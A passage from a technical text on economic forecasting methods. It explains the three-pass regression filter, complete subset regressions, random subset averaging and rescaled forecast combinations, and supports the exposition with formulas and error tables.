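Kelly and Pruitt (2015), in *The three-pass regression filter*, build supervised factors from ordinary regressions alone. They first circulated the method in a 2011 working paper. In the simplest version, which uses the target to guide the factor, the three passes are:

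1. For each predictor, regress its past values on the target. The slope $\hat\phi_i$ measures how strongly the predictor moves with the target.
2. For each date, regress the values of all the predictors on their slopes $\hat\phi_i$. The slope from this regression is the estimated factor $\hat F_t$ for that date.
3. Regress the target on $\hat F_t$, and forecast from the latest value.

The second pass consists of $T$ regressions, each with $N$ observations, one for each predictor. In the first pass, the forecaster can replace the target with other series, called *proxies*, that economic theory links to the target.

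If the predictors are standardised and the second pass has no constant, $\hat F_t$ is proportional to $\sum_i\hat\beta_i x_{it}$. This sum is the first partial-least-squares component and also the index used by the mean combination. The third pass estimates the scale of this index, which the mean combination fixes at $1/N$.

Including a constant in the second pass makes each predictor's weight $\hat\phi_i$ minus the average slope, so a predictor with a small positive slope can get a negative weight. In the example where only $x_1$ matters, the index becomes $x_1 - x_2$ and loses 60% of the predictable variance, compared with 3% without a constant. If all the slopes are equal, the second pass cannot run. Reversing the sign of one predictor also changes the forecast, even though the sign is usually an arbitrary choice. These problems are most severe with few predictors and shrink when there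 are many with slopes of both signs.

Kelly and Pruitt prove that the forecast approaches the best possible one as both $N$ and $T$ grow. The forecaster needs to specify only the number of factors that matter for the target, however many others drive the predictors. In the earlier example with five equally strong factors, the mean combination lost 69% of the predictable variance, but its index has exactly the right direction. One pass through the filter would therefore recover all of the predictable variance, apart from estimation error. If the factors differ in strength, the first index gives more weight to the strong ones, and the forecaster needs a second index.

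The closest evidence on real data comes from partial least squares, which the filter generalises. *Revisiting Useful Approaches to Data-Rich Macroeconomic Forecasting* compares partial least squares with principal components and Bayesian regression on a large monthly US data set, over several subperiods. Partial least squares and Bayesian regression usually forecast best. In simulations, these two methods performed similarly when the predictors had a clear factor structure, and both did better than principal components when the factors were weak.

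Bayesian regression shrinks all the slopes and does not use the target to form any index. It still did about as well, which suggests that principal components did worse because the method drops some components entirely. Boot and Keijsers' results for ridge regression also support this conclusion.

### Averaging larger regressions

The other way to build a mixture is to start from the combination and put more predictors in each regression. Elliott, Gargano and Timmermann's *complete subset regressions*, described earlier, do this by averaging all $k$-predictor regressions. Setting $k=1$ gives the mean combination, and $k=N$ gives the full regression. With many predictors, the number of regressions grows quickly as $k$ rises above one. *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) gives the example of 30 predictors and $k=8$, which requires 5,852,925 regressions. Forecasters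 therefore either select a smaller set of predictors first or draw subsets at random. *High-dimensional point forecast combinations for emergency department demand* (2025) describes averaging 1,000 randomly drawn regressions to forecast hospital admissions.

Larger subsets shrink less. If every pair of predictors has correlation $\rho$ and all the true slopes are equal, the average keeps a fraction

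$$\frac kN\left[1+\frac{(N-k)\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}\right]$$

of each slope. The first term is what the method keeps when the predictors are uncorrelated, and the second comes from the omitted predictors whose effects the included ones pick up.

The table applies this formula to 131 predictors with correlations of 0.2 and 360 months of data. The last three columns show the percentage by which the MSFE, including estimation error, exceeds $\sigma^2$.

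| Method | Share of each slope kept | True $R^2$ of 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 0% | 0.50 | 2.04 | 11.1 |
| Mean combination ($k=1$) | 21% | 0.33 | 1.30 | 7.0 |
| Subsets of 5 | 57% | 0.22 | 0.51 | 2.2 |
| Subsets of 10 | 74% | 0.37 | 0.48 | 1.1 |
| Subsets of 20 | 86% | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.2 |
| One-factor forecast | 100% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Using five predictors at a time instead of one improves the forecast in every column. The best subset size rises with predictability, from about five when the target is almost unpredictable to more than ten when the $R^2$ is 10%. The one-factor forecast is still best in every column except the first, because this example has one common factor and equal slopes, which are ideal conditions for it.

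The backtest by Leroux and colleagues fits the link between predictability and subset size. In it, averages of regressions with 10 or 20 predictors usually forecast US industrial production best outside recessions, and industrial production is much easier to predict than stock returns.

For the equity premium, smaller subsets of predictors worked best. In *Out-of-sample equity premium prediction: A complete subset quantile regression approach*, Meligkotsidou, Panopoulou and colleagues compared four methods with the historical mean. Two use ordinary regressions, and the other two use *quantile regressions*, which estimate quantiles of the return, such as the median or the lower quartile. The quantile methods then average several of these estimates into one forecast, which limits the influence of extreme returns.

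| | One predictor at a time | Subsets of predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regressions | 3.58% | 4.10% |
| Quantile regressions | 4.06% | 5.64% |

The entries are out-of-sample R-squareds. With ordinary regressions, using subsets of predictors instead of single predictors added about half a percentage point. Switching to quantile regressions with one predictor at a time added about the same amount. Luck alone can produce differences this large in return data. Subsets of two predictors did best among the ordinary regressions, but a forecaster would not have known this in advance, so Meligkotsidou and colleagues also developed a rule that chooses the subset size $k$ at each date from past data.

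Larger subsets do not help enough when most models in the pool are poor. *Forecasting U.S. equity market volatility with attention and sentiment to the economy* (2025) gives this as a reason to rank the subset regressions by their discounted past errors and average only the most accurate group, with a 25% trimmed mean. The ranking uses 500 past forecasts, but with a discount factor of 0.95 an error loses half its weight in about 14 periods, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the most recent 50 or so errors.

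*Random Subset Averaging* (2025) averages in two layers. It draws several groups of random subsets of predictors, combines the forecasts within each group and then combines the groups. If all the groups are the same size and both layers use equal weights, the result is one large average, so the second layer matters only when the forecaster estimates some of the weights. The paper proves that the method is optimal in large samples under mild conditions, but estimating weights has usually hurt accuracy most in small samples.

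### Re-estimating the scale

Since the mean combination's index often has about the right direction and the wrong size, the smallest possible change is to estimate the size. Lin, Wu and Zhou proposed this in 2018 for corporate bond returns and called it *iterated combination*. The forecast is

$$\hat y^{\,iter}_{T+h} = \bar y+\hat\delta\left(\hat y^{\,comb}_{T+h}-\bar y\right).$$

The forecaster estimates $\delta$ by comparing past combination forecasts with the actual outcomes. At $\delta=0$ the formula gives the historical mean, and at $\delta=1$ the mean combination. A value above one undoes some of the shrinkage. The first partial-least-squares component uses the same index but estimates the scale from the same data as the slopes. Past forecasts of unseen data give a fairer estimate but require a hold-out period.

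Estimating one number from $H$ past forecasts adds about $\sigma^2/H$ to the MSFE, which is 0.56% of $\sigma^2$ with 180 months. In the setting of the table above, the rescaled combination's MSFE exceeds $\sigma^2$ by about 0.75% when the true $R^2$ is 0.5%, by 0.82% when it is 2%, and by 0.86% when it is 10%, compared with 0.33%, 1.30% and 7.0% for the plain mean combination. Rescaling lowers the MSFE once the $R^2$ exceeds about 1.2%, and the gain is very large for a predictable target. For monthly stock returns, the combination's main advantage is its heavy shrinkage, which rescaling removes.

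Results on real data are less encouraging than this arithmetic. Han and colleagues estimated a slope above one for individual stocks, which would suggest that rescaling helps, but it was not significantly different from one. For Chan and colleagues' 215 series, the first component was close to a rescaled average, and it forecast less accurately than the plain average at every horizon. Those forecasts already predicted a level well, so the right scale was close to one and rescaling could add little. Rescaling is much more likely to help an average of 131 single-predictor forecasts of output growth, because that average barely differs from an autoregression.
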